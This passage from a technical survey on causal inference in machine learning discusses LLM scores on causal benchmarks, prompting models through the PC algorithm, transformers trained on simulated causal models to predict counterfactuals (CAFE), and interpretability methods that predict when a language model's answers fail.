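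The table does not fully support this conclusion. Collider bias has the easiest shortcut, yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol do much worse than the random forest on collider bias questions. On counterfactual questions, the random forest does no better than guessing, while the two newest models with reasoning answer more than 93% correctly, so they are not relying on the surface features that Clarke and colleagues identified. High accuracy without the graph is also ambiguous. If the given probabilities are enough to answer a question in most of CLadder's stories, a model that reasons correctly loses little without the graph. Even without the probabilities, a model may be able to use general knowledge about the story to judge which answer is more likely.

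Unfamiliar variables made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 with reasoning. It scored 94.1% on CLadder's questions with nonsense words in place of familiar ones, and 95.2% on stories whose causal relations contradict common sense. A model that only recited causal facts should have failed on both. However, these questions use the same templates as the others, so the model may still have used shortcuts in the phrasing. *Caliper* similarly tests 14 models by replacing meaningful names with placeholders while keeping the graph and probabilities. *Vernier* (2026) uses the same replacement to examine whether models that do worse have lost the information or only represent it differently.

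Clarke and colleagues also used *CounterBench* (2025), a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, with or without reasoning, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. The language models' uniform scores may reflect the scoring or the prompt, which demanded a one-word answer, rather than their ability, because the same models differ widely on CLadder's counterfactuals. Repeating the test and letting the models write out their reasoning would help to clarify this.

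The same study shows that what models learn from training on causal questions transfers to another benchmark. Training on 16,000 examples raised four open models' scores on CLadder from between 52% and 64% to over 94%. Training on 4,000 examples raised their scores on CounterBench from chance to between 59% and 72%. The random forest also transfers, so the models did not necessarily learn causal inference.

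In newer tests, models analyse data instead of solving short puzzles. *CausalDS* (2026) tested twelve models on problems that included realistic cases with an instrumental variable. Scores on these cases ranged from 31% to 95%, and GPT-6 scored highest.

### Adding causal steps

A developer can have a model follow a causal procedure instead of training it on more answers. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to Corr2Cause using the PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links between variables that are independent or become so once others are known, and then works out the directions of the arrows. The researchers turned each step into a question and added the model's answers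 to the next prompt.

This procedure improved the results of five language models. The improvement persisted when the variables were renamed and the questions reworded, whereas models trained on Corr2Cause's answers lost theirs. The procedure applies to any set of variables, which may not be true of a pattern in the wording. However, people supplied the procedure, so the result shows that the models could follow an algorithm for causal inference, but not whether they would have chosen it themselves.

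*NoisyCausal* (2026) adds irrelevant variables and other disturbances to problems generated from a structural causal model (SCM). It has a language model first list the variables, then draw a causal graph, and finally use the graph to answer. This worked better than standard prompts. The improvement may come from the graph, or it may come simply from dividing the problem into steps. To tell which, one could compare the method with a prompt that has as many steps but no graph, and with one that supplies a wrong graph.

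Studies of video world models need the same control. These models predict how a scene will continue after an action, such as a robot pushing a cup. Some developers have begun to insert causal reasoning between the action and the predicted frames. If the predictions improve, the cause could be the causal content, the additional computation or the extra training annotations. A fair comparison would require training a second model on descriptions of the same scenes that are equally long and detailed but leave out what causes what. Both models should also be tested on actions that are rare in the training videos, because a model can predict familiar sequences from correlations alone.

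### Learning from simulated causal models

Developers can train a network directly on causal inference for tabular data, because they can simulate as many SCMs as they like and compute the right answers. Do-PFN and CausalPFN are trained this way. Given a person's characteristics, Do-PFN predicts the distribution of an outcome under an intervention, and CausalPFN predicts its average. Both answer questions about interventions, the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. CausalPFN assumes that no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome.

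Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to counterfactuals with *CAFE*, which is unrelated to the feature-construction method of the same name. Its training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a random causal graph with 3 to 64 variables. Give each variable that has causes a random small neural network as its mechanism, usually with added noise.
2. Generate 2,000 cases. Choose a treatment and an outcome at random, set the treatment to a new value, and recompute every case with the same noise.
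3. Give a transformer (the type of network used in language models) a table of some of the original cases, the complete record of one further case, and the new treatment value.
4. Train it to predict that case's counterfactual outcome.

The training loss is the average of

−log q(y′ | v, t, D),

where D is the table, v is the individual's record, t is the new treatment value, y′ is the true counterfactual and q is the probability the network assigns to it. After training, a user supplies a new table and gets a prediction in a fraction of a second, without providing a graph or training the network further.

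With additive noise, no hidden variables and enough data, a counterfactual remains uncertain only if the causal graph does too. Han and colleagues illustrate this with three Gaussian variables, each with variance 1 and each pair with a correlation of 0.5. Six causal orderings fit these data equally well. If we raise the treatment by 3 units, the outcome stays the same in the three orderings where it comes before the treatment, rises by 1.5 in two others, and rises by 1 in the last. If all six orderings are equally probable beforehand, the correct probabilities for these results are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

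CAFE's predictions came close to such distributions when it had 1,000 cases to learn from. This is an advantage over the generators described earlier, which give one answer based on one graph. But the equal probabilities come from the simulator. If the simulator had more often produced treatments that precede outcomes, the same data would have led to a different prediction.

The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared) on simulated data sets where the exact distribution of the data determines the counterfactual.

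| Data set | Assume no change | Best of seven other methods | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Weak arrows | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Large backdoor | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Nonlinear Simpson | 1.36 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Symmetric Simpson | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.20 |

CAFE had the lowest error on six of seven data sets. In the last row, however, it was only slightly better than assuming the intervention changes nothing. None of the methods received the true graph, so the comparison does not show that CAFE would beat a causal normalizing flow with the correct graph.

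Han and colleagues also tested CAFE on data that violate its assumptions. In a simulated factory with 104 unobserved variables, CAFE predicted whether a part would have passed inspection under a different pressing force. At one force, it was right 98% of the time, compared with 93% for assuming that the result would not change. At another, it was right 100% of the time, compared with 12% for the same assumption. The results are encouraging, but the true counterfactuals were available only because the factory was simulated.

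### What the causal training contributes

One comparison comes close to isolating the causal training. CAFE uses the architecture of LimiX, a general model for tables. Han and colleagues also used LimiX itself to predict outcomes from the treatment and the other variables. Such a prediction is an average for similar people, so they added back the part of the individual's outcome that the average did not explain:

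y′ = y + μ(x, t) − μ(x, t₀),

where y is the observed outcome, t₀ the actual treatment, and μ(x, t) the predicted average for people with characteristics x. This performs the abduction step in a simple way, by keeping the individual's noise. It is exact if the averages are correct, none of the characteristics is affected by the treatment, and the outcome is not a direct cause of the treatment.

Where these conditions held, the adjusted LimiX had errors of only 0.03 to 0.06 on three of the four tasks. It failed when treatment and outcome both influenced a third variable but not each other. Treatment and outcome are then associated among people with the same value of the third variable, and LimiX counted this association as an effect. Its error was 0.68, compared with 0.06 for CAFE. Ordinary training was enough for causal problems that reduced to predicting averages, and causal training helped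 most on the others.

The benefit depends on what the simulator covers. Han and colleagues trained a second version of CAFE on simulations in which the treatment always affected the outcome and nothing else. Its error was 0.39 on the task with the third variable. In another task, the outcome caused the treatment, so the correct prediction was no change. The restricted version had an error of 1.20 on that task, while the full version's error was almost zero. Within its narrower range, the restricted version was slightly more accurate than the full one on some tasks, with an error of 0.13 compared with 0.15 on the large backdoor data. A developer therefore no longer has to draw the graph for each new table, but still has to decide which kinds of graph and mechanism the simulator should produce.

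### Causal variables inside a language model

If ordinary training sometimes produces causal structure, researchers can look for it in the trained model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such structure to predict when a language model's answers would be wrong. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one task was to judge whether an item's price lay between two amounts.

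Researchers start with a simple causal model of how to solve the task. If the task is to check whether a price falls between two amounts, the model's variables might record whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one. Researchers then search for the part of the network's internal activity that plays the role of each variable. To test a candidate, they copy that activity from one prompt into the network while it processes another, and check whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts.

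To judge a new prompt, a method called *counterfactual simulation* copies its activity into k prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The score is

(1/k) · Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = y_i],

where ŷ_i is the answer after copying, y_i is the answer the causal model predicts, and 1[·] is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. A low score suggests that the network did not compute the variable properly, so its answer to the new prompt is probably wrong.

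The table gives each method's ROC-AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones on the price task.

| Method | Usual format | Different currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier trained on the last word's activity | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Classifier trained on the causal variables' activity | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

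This resembles the earlier comparison of causes with effects as predictors. The classifiers did better than the causal method under familiar conditions but worse after the change. On this task, testing how the causal variables affect the output made a larger difference than locating them in the network, since a classifier trained on those variables also lost most of its accuracy.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changes tested across five tasks. It has less information to use when nobody knows how the model solves a task. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the model's own confidence performed better, scoring 0.810 against 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues suggest that the causal model of this task was very incomplete because the questions have little in common except their format.

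This evidence is firmer than that for most claims about the inside of a network, because the researchers could check each prediction against the correct answer to the prompt. It supports a limited link between causal structure and robustness, since causal variables that arose in ordinary training helped an observer recognise errors under new conditions, but the language model still made those errors.
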